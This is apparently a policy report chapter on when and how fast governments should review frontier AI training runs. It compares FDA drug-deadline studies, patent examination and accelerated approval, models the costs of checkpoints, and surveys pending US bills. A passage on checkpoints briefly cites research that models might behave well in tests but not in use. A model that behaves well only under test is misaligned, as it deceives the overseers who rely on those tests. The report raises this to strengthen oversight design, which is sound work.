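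The order left room for some earlier contact, because developers may ask the government about models still "under development". If officials tested unfinished copies during training, part of the review would overlap with work the developer had to do anyway. But the ban on mandatory licensing covers the development of models as well as their release. President Biden's 2023 order went slightly further on training by requiring developers to notify the government before certain very large runs. It did not make them wait for an answer, and Trump revoked it at the start of his second term.

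Neither review tested whether the government could maintain a refusal. Both companies had their models on the market within three weeks, after changes that did not require them to write off their training costs.

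## What deadlines and fast tracks do to scrutiny

The US government's AI reviews in 2026 were too few and too secret to show what was lost by doing them quickly. Regulators of medicines and patents have made many thousands of decisions under time pressure, and researchers have studied how those decisions turned out.

### Four ways to decide sooner

A government that wants quicker reviews can hire more reviewers, set a deadline, ask for less evidence, or approve projects now and collect the rest of the evidence later.

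Suppose a review office receives 12 projects a year, and each takes six staff-months to examine properly. The office needs six full-time reviewers. If it has only four, it can finish eight projects a year, and its queue grows by four.

Hiring two more reviewers stops the queue from growing without reducing the work reviewers do on any project. The office has to pay and train them, however, and extra staff can't shorten a step that simply takes time.

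A deadline appeals to politicians because it costs almost nothing. But if the four reviewers have to decide all 12 projects within the year, they can spend only four staff-months on each, so they have to leave out a third of the work, and outsiders may never learn which third. A deadline does less harm in an office that has enough staff but lets projects sit unread, because there it mainly makes reviewers start sooner.

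Asking for less evidence also reduces the office's work. The office misses any problems the omitted evidence would have revealed, but critics can at least see what it no longer checks.

A reviewer who approves first and collects evidence later gives up the chance to refuse before anyone is exposed to the danger. The reviewer also has less leverage, because the applicant already has its approval.

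### Paying for more reviewers

In the 1980s, patients' groups and drug companies complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve new medicines. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying fees with their applications, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, it promised to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for an ordinary drug, reduced to 10 in 1997, and six months for a "priority" drug, one expected to be a significant improvement over existing treatments.

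A 2002 GAO report on the fees found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. At least some of this drop was due to the extra staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,034 drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each additional employee in FDA's drug centre, a drug's chance of approval in a given month was about 0.1 percent higher, so a hundred more employees would raise it by roughly 10 percent.

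The evidence that the extra speed did no harm is weaker. GAO found that about 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few drugs were withdrawn in each period that GAO could easily have missed a moderate increase.

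Two 2008 studies of side-effect reports disagree. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* found more serious side effects among drugs that were reviewed faster, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* found no such link. GAO also reported that the law had left FDA less money for its other work, so some of the harm may have occurred outside drug review.

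This is fairly good evidence that more reviewers can speed up decisions without a large increase in harm. It doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because the same law introduced the deadlines and the extra reviewers.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Among priority drugs still under review at the start of each month, Carpenter and colleagues found that approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. No such peak existed before the law. For ordinary drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after Congress moved it. It is hard to explain that shift except by the deadline.

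In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

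The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter accepted that the team had omitted "four or five" black-box warnings but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's records, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. After corrections, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline had a serious safety problem, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

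These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were mistakes, the near-deadline rate would fall to 10 percent, so the two sides had good reason to argue over individual drugs.

The 2012 study used a larger set of 337 drugs and took account of the disease each drug treated, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority status. The near-deadline drugs again did worse:

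| Later problem | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |

The near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. The ranges are so wide that the size of the effect is very uncertain, although both exclude no difference.

Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed even that in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA has an interest in defending its own decisions, but its staff also know its records better than anyone else.

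Some later research supports Carpenter. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) covers 222 medicines that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline. They were less than half as frequent among medicines reviewed in under 200 days, so fast reviews are not necessarily careless. The medicines reviewed fastest may have been those with the clearest evidence.

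The difficulty of some drugs, rather than deadline pressure, may explain part of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided as the deadline approaches, and they may cause more problems however carefully they are reviewed. But the comparison group in Carpenter's studies also included drugs that missed the deadline and took even longer. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have had plenty of problems too.

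Calendar dates help avoid this difficulty, because a drug doesn't become harder to judge in December. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that 18.64 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice what an even spread across the year would produce. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to "desk-clearing", in which officials hurry to finish work before a break. Companies might also time their applications around the calendar, but the pattern suggests that even an informal deadline can make a review less careful.

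The damage probably occurs in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA sent fewer drugs to its outside advisers after the deadlines began. A reviewer short of time may reach the right decision and still give doctors an incomplete warning.

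None of these studies included drugs that FDA turned down, so they don't show whether deadlines also caused mistaken refusals. Carpenter and colleagues point out that refusing an application before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, which is less risky for FDA's reputation than approving a bad drug. They also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful medicines sooner.

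### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve legal protection, spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the time allowed according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. In written answers to a Senate committee, law professor Wasserman explained that the office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the time allowed by roughly 10 to 15 percent. After five promotions, each with a 12.5 percent cut, an examiner would have about half as much time per application as at the start.

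This rule lets researchers compare the same examiner with more and less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through their promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

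Experienced examiners grant more patents, according to earlier research by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat cited by the law blog Written Description (2014). If experience were the main cause of the higher grant rate, the rate should rise gradually between promotions. Frakes and Wasserman found that it rose mainly when examiners were promoted and their hours for review fell. A promotion can also bring more independence from supervisors, so lack of time may not explain the entire increase.

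The two authors later proposed giving examiners more time. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) objected that their whole argument rested on a harmful belief that the patent office grants too many bad patents. The article disputed how serious the problem is, and called the conclusions about examination time "seemingly innocuous".

The patent evidence is stronger than the drug evidence in one respect, because it compares the same examiner working with different amounts of time. But a patent office may respond to time pressure differently from other reviewers. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is expected to grant it. By contrast, a new drug stays off the market until FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.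 Time pressure is more likely to produce bad approvals when the reviewer has to find a reason to refuse than when the applicant has to prove its case.

### Less evidence, or evidence later

FDA has also accepted less evidence for some drugs. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim found in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020) that about 81 percent of the new drugs approved from 1995 to 1997 had support from at least two major trials, compared with 53 percent from 2015 to 2017. A second trial protects against a lucky result in the first, but it may be impractical for a rare disease and unnecessary for a drug with a very large effect. The change alone therefore doesn't show that FDA's standards became too low.

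Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets companies provide part of the evidence after a drug is approved. The agency can approve a drug for a serious illness if it improves a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

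Many of these trials have run late. In September 2022 the HHS inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the two main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. Some delays had good reasons, such as too few patients with a rare disease. But approval makes the trial harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study where they might not receive it.

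The completed trials often failed to show a benefit. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied 46 accelerated approvals granted to cancer drugs more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in only 20 cases. FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval. Ten had been withdrawn, and the other seven were still waiting for a final decision.

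Withdrawing an approval can also take years. As with a nearly finished dam, it is harder to stop something people already rely on than to refuse it at the start. FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a much larger trial found that it didn't work. FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the decision and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, 12 years after its approval.

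In December 2022 Congress strengthened the system. FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out diligently. The first power probably matters most, because FDA can use it while the company still needs approval. Many trials take years, so it is too early to tell how well the reform works.

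Powers like these help only if an agency uses them. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, reported some years ago that FDA had never fined a company for failing to complete studies it owed after approval. FDA staff pointed out that 88 percent of these studies were on schedule in the 2015 financial year. That is much better than the record for accelerated approvals, but the figure covers many smaller obligations as well as confirmatory trials.

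### The national priority vouchers

The FDA's newest fast track combined a short deadline with extra attention from senior officials. In June 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced national priority vouchers, which entitled a company to a decision on a particular drug in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12.

A drug qualified for a voucher if it served at least one of five national priorities, including affordable prices and manufacturing in the United States. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, voucher drugs had to meet the same standards as any other. The agency's scientists made their own recommendation, then discussed it with a council of senior officials. The usual FDA centre still made the final decision.

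The one to two months didn't include all of the work. Voucher holders could submit parts of an application as they finished them, and FDA promised a decision within months of receiving the complete application. This is a sensible way to save time, because reviewers can start on the laboratory data while the company is still writing up its trials. But it also means the official review time understates how long the review took. By March 2026, *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) was reporting doubts about Makary's claims of speed.

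Peter Stein, a former head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, thought the timetable was unreasonable and called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation. Other critics argued in a June 2026 letter, published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), that priorities outside FDA's responsibilities had made the selection of drugs political and that the short reviews endangered consumers. A company's promise to lower its prices may well be good for patients, but it is not evidence that reviewers can safely examine its drug in two months.

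*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 voucher drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Nine others were still in the programme. The last is unaccounted for, and the FDA may have refused it or the company may have withdrawn it. The approvals are too recent to show whether these drugs will have more safety problems than others.

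McGovern's article cites a Reuters report that the FDA had shelved the programme. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and the council did not examine the two most recently approved voucher drugs. The FDA's career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the remaining nine. HHS disputes that the programme has ended and says the agency is using comments from a June hearing to improve it.

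FDA was also short of staff, with more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 after losing much of its workforce the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). If reviewers have to finish reviewing a few favoured drugs in two months, they have less time for everything else. FDA has not published figures showing how much the vouchers delayed other applications. Such figures would be useful because a fast track can look very successful if nobody counts the projects it delays.

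### A 90-day clock for pathogen research

The July 2026 policy on pathogen research gives the new review body a target of 90 calendar days, which it should meet "to the extent practicable". The 90 days start when the body receives the review materials. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the body takes longer, or whether the count pauses while researchers answer its questions.

A soft deadline of this kind puts less pressure on reviewers than the FDA's, which has money attached. The review body risks little more than embarrassment if it misses the date, so it has less reason to approve a project it hasn't finished examining, but applicants can't rely on the date. Its staff may also have a lot of other work, since the policy lets them audit researchers' declarations that their projects need no review.

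The target covers only the last part of the process. Before that part begins, the researchers and their university have to identify the project as potentially dangerous and send the funding agency an initial analysis. If the agency wants to fund the project, the researchers and university then have to prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. No time limit applies to that work.

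In the SARS-CoV-2 case of 2022 to 2024, the team waited about 29 months, but the panel had the completed papers for at most six of them. If the panel had met a 90-day target, the total wait would still have been about 26 months, and with a 30-day review it would have been 24. A reviewer under pressure could also make its record look better by declaring papers incomplete, since the review period does not start until they are complete.

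Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim found that the FDA's drug review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. But the total time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years, because most of that time came before the review.

The 2026 policy also has a fast track. The head of a funding agency can request an expedited review if the research responds directly to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The agency head must first consult the president's science and national security advisers. The review body has to finish within 30 days, or sooner if a national security matter is urgent.

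Research during an outbreak can lose its value within weeks, so expedited review makes sense for emergencies. The "critical to national security" criterion is much broader, and the policy doesn't define it. The agency must also believe that the potential benefits exceed the potential risks before it can request expedited review. Reviewers are supposed to assess much of this themselves, and they may be reluctant to contradict a senior official who has already made that judgment.

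A 30-day review could still be thorough if the body put its other cases aside, but those cases would then take longer. The policy requires the body to publish an annual report on its recommendations. If the report separates expedited cases from ordinary ones, outsiders can see whether the fast track ever leads to a refusal.

### Checking whether a fast review still works

A regulator can check a fast track by counting refusals, following up on conditions, looking at the dates of its decisions and recording problems that appear later. AI reviewers could do all of this, although some results would take years.

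A fast track that never refuses a project may be a formality, but a short run of approvals is weak evidence of this. Suppose the ordinary route refuses 15 percent of projects. An equally strict fast track would have a 14 percent chance of approving 12 projects in a row, and the chance would fall below 5 percent only at 19 in a row. The fast track might also receive better projects. Some applicants withdraw or change a project when they expect a refusal, so the regulator should count withdrawals and major changes as well as refusals.

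This is easy to measure for AI if the government publishes the outcomes. At the recent rate of about two new frontier models a month, a reviewer would decide 19 cases in less than ten months. Outsiders can't measure this for the 2026 US reviews because the government published too little about them. Agencies can also stop publishing such information. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA seems to have stopped publishing its letters rejecting drugs.

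If a reviewer approves a model on condition that the developer improves its security or finishes certain tests, each condition needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The regulator can then publish the share of conditions that developers met on time and what happened to developers who were late. This would take very little work because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

AI tests are harder to check than drug trials. Carpenter, who led the research on drug deadlines, compares AI with medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Drug trials are difficult to hide because companies have to register the drug and run the trials in hospitals with outside doctors. An AI developer can run its tests entirely on its own computers, so a reviewer would need access to those computers.

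AI models also go out of date quickly. If a developer has a year to produce the missing evidence, most customers may have moved to the next model before the results arrive. The reviewer could withhold approval of the next model until the developer finishes testing the first one. That would not help if anyone could already download the first model.

If approvals bunch just before the deadline, the deadline is affecting the work. This isn't always bad, since people often finish work when it is due and may still do it well. But the regulator can use the bunching to decide which approvals to examine more closely. To make this possible, a reviewer of AI models would only need to publish the dates when it received each model, asked its last question and made its decision. If 24 decisions were spread evenly over a 30-day window, two or three would fall in the last three days. Twelve in those three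 days would be a clear sign of bunching.

The most important measure is whether quickly approved projects cause more harm later, but it also takes the longest to assess. The corrected 2008 drug study needed 314 drugs, approved over 13 years, to find a difference between 15 and 5 percent. An AI reviewer handling 24 models a year would also need about 13 years to collect that many cases, and by then the early models would have little in common with the latest ones.

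Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulators usually know what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. Nobody has comparable estimates for many of the harms a frontier AI model might cause. A regulator could still decide in advance which events to count, including emergency withdrawals, serious misuse and discoveries of ways around a model's safeguards. These happen more often than disasters, so a difference would show up sooner, although the count would also depend on how hard people looked for these events.

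The regulator could get an answer much faster by choosing a few approved models at random each year and having a different team review them again without a deadline. If the second team regularly found serious problems that the first had missed, the regulator would know within months that its reviewers needed more time or more colleagues.

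## When in a training project a review should happen

Refusing a training run early wastes little money, but at that point nobody knows much about the model. A reviewer can test the model later in the project, but by then the developer has spent most of the money. In the earlier example, a $500 million run produces a model worth $600 million to society. Once the developer has spent $50 million, a refusal saves $450 million, so the reviewer should approve the run only if the expected harm, H, is below $150 million. Once the developer has spent $400 million, a refusal saves only $100 million, so the limit rises to $500 million.

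### What better information is worth

Suppose 20 percent of proposed runs would produce a model that does $1 billion of harm, and the rest would do none. The expected harm H of an untested run is then $200 million, and approving every run would leave society $100 million worse off per run on average. Testing lets the reviewer stop some of the dangerous runs. Assume the test never gives a false alarm and catches more of the dangerous runs as training advances.

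| Spent when the reviewer tests | Dangerous runs caught | Average result per run |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 50% | −$15 million |
| $200 million | 90% | +$26 million |
| $400 million | 100% | $0 |
| $500 million | 100% | −$20 million |

The $26 million is the average gain per run. Out of 100 runs, 80 are harmless and gain $100 million each. The reviewer stops 18 dangerous runs after $200 million has been spent on each, and misses two, which lose a net $900 million each. The total gain is $2.6 billion.

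The best time for a single test is therefore partway through the run, but only because of how quickly the test improves as training proceeds. If a test at $50 million already caught 90 percent of the dangerous runs, the average gain would be $53 million and there would be no reason to wait. The figures also leave out harm during training, such as theft of the unfinished model, and including it would favour an earlier decision.

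### Deciding before the developer commits to chips

A $450 million lease that the developer can't cancel would raise the limit on H from $150 million to $600 million before training began, unless the chips had another use.

Reviewing a training run before the developer leases computing power prevents the lease from creating pressure to approve the run. A clause that cancels the lease if the reviewer refuses approval also prevents this, although a cloud company would charge for it. The law could also require the reviewer to ignore any commitment the developer made before approval, as the Atomic Energy Commission had to do with the Fermi reactor.

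The largest developers buy computing in bulk years before they plan a particular run, so they may always have chips committed. This only partly weakens the case for refusing a run, because the chips can do other work. If they keep 80 percent of their value in other work, refusing the run saves $360 million and the limit on H is $240 million. Reviewing before the lease matters most for a start-up that rents one huge cluster for one model.

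The main weakness of such an early review is that the plan will change. A reviewer who decides before the developer's small experiments finish may approve a run that never takes place. An approval should therefore list the features of the plan that the developer can't change without asking again.

### One approval for several runs

If a developer plans ten runs in a year and each needs a 30-day review, the reviews would add up to 300 days. A family approval replaces the ten reviews with one decision that covers any run within stated limits, including restarts after a technical failure.

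Aircraft regulation works in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of duplicates, as Mark and Scher explain in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). But copies of an aircraft are nearly identical, while two AI models of the same size may differ more. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training, or new software built around a model, can change how dangerous it is. They also raise the possibility that a new model very similar to an existing one might not need to count as new.

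A limit on computation alone would miss small but capable models such as o1-mini. The approval could also end when any model in the family passes an agreed score on a test of, for example, breaking into computer systems. Developers will press for generous limits, and those limits will soon be out of date. The computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a ceiling set at twice the largest previous run would be reached in about five months.

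### Checkpoints with stopping conditions

Smith wants licences to require tests at regular intervals during training. He notes that by January 2024 several AI companies had said they would not continue with a model if safety tests during training found serious problems. A stopping condition makes such a promise enforceable. Before the run starts, the developer and the reviewer agree on a test, who will carry it out, and what result will halt the run.

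The advantage is that they choose the result while a refusal would still save $450 million. Near the end of a run a refusal saves little, so they will be tempted to waive the condition. The law could make waivers harder by requiring a different official, who would have no earlier approval to defend, to sign them and publish the reasons.

Vague conditions lead to disputes later. NIH and EcoHealth Alliance, for example, disagreed over whether the Wuhan experiments had breached the conditions of EcoHealth's grant. For an AI training run, the condition should specify which saved copy of the model the testers get, how much computing time the model has for each task and how many attempts count.

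A model can pass a review and still be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use, and that test questions can leak into the training data. Post-training may also add abilities after the last checkpoint. A pass should therefore allow only the next stage of the project, and the developer should need another approval after post-training, before its own staff start using the model widely.

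### A clock that starts with the application

A time limit that starts on the day of application would also cover the paperwork stage, where the SARS-CoV-2 team struggled for a long time. A limit on the panel's time alone would not have shortened that stage. The reviewer might have five days to list anything missing, after which the application counts as complete. It would then have 30 days to decide, and could pause the clock only for written questions and for no more than 15 days in total. The developer would get an answer within 50 days.

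Either side can abuse these rules. A reviewer short of time may send a long list of questions on the last day, and a developer may answer slowly and badly, hoping that time runs out. Requiring questions by the twentieth day deals with the first problem. To deal with the second, the 15-day limit should count only the reviewer's pauses, so a developer who takes a month to answer a question waits a month longer.

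Any fixed deadline also risks the hurried approvals that researchers found with medicines. If reviewers could extend the deadline once, by ten days and with published reasons, they would have an alternative to approving a project they hadn't finished examining. If they used the extension in most cases, the original deadline was probably too early.

### When time runs out

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the rules can either let the training run start or make it wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to test a model before release but lets the developer go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. CAISI could not block the release even if it did finish in time. The institute argues that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A government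 could therefore effectively end the review by cutting CAISI's budget.

If a project is refused whenever reviewers don't decide in time, a shortage of staff can block training, and an official who dislikes a company can stop its project without giving a reason.

The better default depends on how risky an unexamined run is. Just before the start, with $50 million spent, the limit on H is $150 million. If 20 percent of such runs are dangerous, H is $200 million and silence should mean refusal. If 10 percent are, H is $100 million and silence should mean approval. A regulator could treat silence as approval for a run that closely resembles earlier ones and as refusal for a run far beyond anything tested so far. For the second kind of run, a missed deadline could also send the application to a more senior official with a week to decide, so that nobody could ignore it.

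### Fees and equal treatment

All of this depends on having enough reviewers. At about two new frontier models a month, fees would have to average $4.2 million per model to cover the $100 million a year that Sexton proposes for CAISI. That is less than the cost of one day of computing on a 90-day, $450 million run. A developer would gain from paying such a fee if it shortened the wait by even a few days.

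Reviewers may come to see applicants as their customers. Sexton raises this risk about the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill under which the government would license private auditors and AI companies would pay the auditors who examine them. These auditors could become rubber stamps. The risk is smaller if the company pays the government, can't choose its reviewer, and owes the same fee whether it is approved or rejected.

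Reviews of rival projects also need to take the same amount of time, counted from the same point in each project, for the reasons in the two-developer example. A maximum review time alone doesn't guarantee this. If developer A gets its decision on day 12 and developer B on day 30, B loses 18 days for reasons that may have nothing to do with the risk of its project. The reviewer could announce every decision on day 30, which would remove A's reason to lobby for speed but make A wait 18 days longer than necessary.

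### Reviewers who already know the systems

An outside reviewer spends part of any review learning how the company works. Reviewers already inside the company can learn this before an application arrives.

Two companies moved in this direction in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

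OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements cover access and reporting, and the companies still decide whether to train and release a model. The agreements are therefore not a form of prior review, but they could make one faster. If learning the systems takes up half of a 30-day review, an embedded team that already knows the systems could finish in 15 days and ask just as many questions. The team could also notice when a developer signs a lease or changes its plan.

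Reviewers who work alongside engineers for a year may come to share their hopes for the model, and a team that approved the start of a run may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Regulators could rotate the reviewers and have someone outside the team make the decision. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Oversight of AI is far less developed than oversight of banks. According to Carpenter and Ezell, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter.

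### A calendar for a 90-day run

Suppose a developer spends 12 weeks and $50 million on preparation, then trains for 90 days at $5 million a day. Officials need 30 days to review a plan or a finished model, and five days to test a saved copy of a partly trained model.

A single 30-day review before training starts adds no delay if the developer applies 30 days before the planned start, because the answer arrives on the last day of preparation. If the developer applies only when preparation is complete, the review delays training by 30 days. That delay costs $150 million if the reserved chips stand idle, or $30 million if the developer keeps 80 percent of their value.

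If the only review comes at the end of training, the chips can move to other work, so the cost comes from releasing the model 30 days late. At the daily losses used earlier, $0.8 million and $10 million, that delay costs between $24 million and $300 million. If the developer would have spent 20 of those days on its own tests anyway, the review delays the release by only 10 days.

With three checkpoints, officials review the plan before training starts, then test copies of the model that the developer saves after 30 and 70 days. Training continues during each test, so the developer spends another five days and $25 million before officials decide.

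| Decision | Already spent | A refusal saves | Approve if H is below | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single review before the start | $50 million | $450 million | $150 million | 0, or 30 if the developer applies late |
| Single review at the end | $500 million | $0 | $600 million | 30, less any overlap |
| Checkpoint before the start | $50 million | $450 million | $150 million | 0 |
| Checkpoint on day 35 | $225 million | $275 million | $325 million | 0, or 5 if the run pauses |
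| Checkpoint on day 75 | $425 million | $75 million | $525 million | 0, or 5 if the run pauses |

With the detection rates from the earlier table, and excluding delay costs, a single review before the start loses an average of $15 million per run and a single review at the end loses $20 million. The three checkpoints gain an average of $48.5 million per run. They do better because they stop half of the dangerous runs when each has cost $50 million, and most of the others before half the run's budget is spent.

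Pausing the run for each test would lower the average gain to about $42 million if the developer keeps 80 percent of the chips' value, and to $8 million if the chips stand idle. Continuing is cheaper because the developer wastes the extra $25 million only in the few runs that fail, but pays for a pause in every run. If officials fear that the model could be stolen, or could attack other systems before it is finished, a pause may still be worth the money.

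The result would not hold under a non-cancellable lease. If the chips had no other use, the limit on H would be $600 million at every checkpoint.

### Time limits in the bills before Congress

The main US proposals concentrate on release and emergencies rather than the start of a run. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The 21 days are a minimum period of access rather than a deadline for a decision. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by the dangerous tasks it can perform, or could perform after modification. A developer may not know whether a model meets that definition until after training and testing, so the rule would be hard to apply to a training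 plan.

The bill's fines start at $100,000 for each day the model stays available. If a developer earned $10 million a day from a new model, skipping the 21-day wait would bring in an extra $210 million, while the minimum fine over 300 days of sales would be $30 million. The government would have to ask for far more than the minimum to make waiting the cheaper choice.

Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the developer bears the burden of a delayed review, because a model can't go on sale without approval. Unless the law also specifies what happens when the reviewer misses a deadline, the model stays off the market until the reviewer approves it.

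The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent rate, developers would release about 36 frontier models in that time.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering unfinished training runs. Its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), covers development as well as deployment. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire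 after 90 days unless renewed. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

Under these rules, a company can continue work unless the government orders a stop, and the order expires unless the government renews it. That protects companies from an indefinite suspension like the one Anthropic might have faced in June. But a 45-day stop would last half as long as the training run in the calendar and cost $225 million in idle chips, so it could end a project even if the order expired on time. Sexton has the opposite complaint, that auditors would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours but nobody would have to decide before release whether the public should get the model.

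According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a developer planning a run would have trouble predicting what might get it stopped. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models in September. The negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, but the three bills Hashim and colleagues describe would not.

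### Does drug approval fit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a government could simply copy the process for approving medicines, in which a company must run tests and the regulator can veto the product based on the results. They see four main difficulties.

A drug is a particular molecule, but an AI model keeps changing, so it is unclear what the regulator has approved. The regulator can partly solve this by approving a family of models and setting limits on their test results, but that doesn't help once other people can download a model and modify it.

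Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms from AI, whereas drug regulators can for liver damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials running stress tests failed to imagine a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers may make the same kind of mistake. This objection applies to every calculation above that uses H. A reviewer can partly avoid it by basing stopping conditions on what testers observe a model can do, rather than on estimates of how often someone would misuse the model. Someone still has to choose the threshold for each ability, and there won't be a threshold for an ability that nobody thought of.

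The regulator may not see all of a developer's tests, or know that a model exists. Embedded reviewers would help it see more of the tests. Carpenter and Ezell accept that data centre operators could detect hidden frontier runs because the runs use so much computing. Detection becomes harder if methods that need less computing let small companies build equally dangerous models.

Finally, developers could move to countries with weaker rules. The authors note that the history of drug regulation is more encouraging than one might expect. European rules were once looser than American ones, but they became stricter instead of pulling American standards down.

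Their general reply to these difficulties is that regulators learn. The United States began regulating medicines in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. AI regulation could start with reporting and testing, then add a veto once the tests are good enough. They also give the best argument against waiting, that the worst accidents might leave a situation that is hard to escape.

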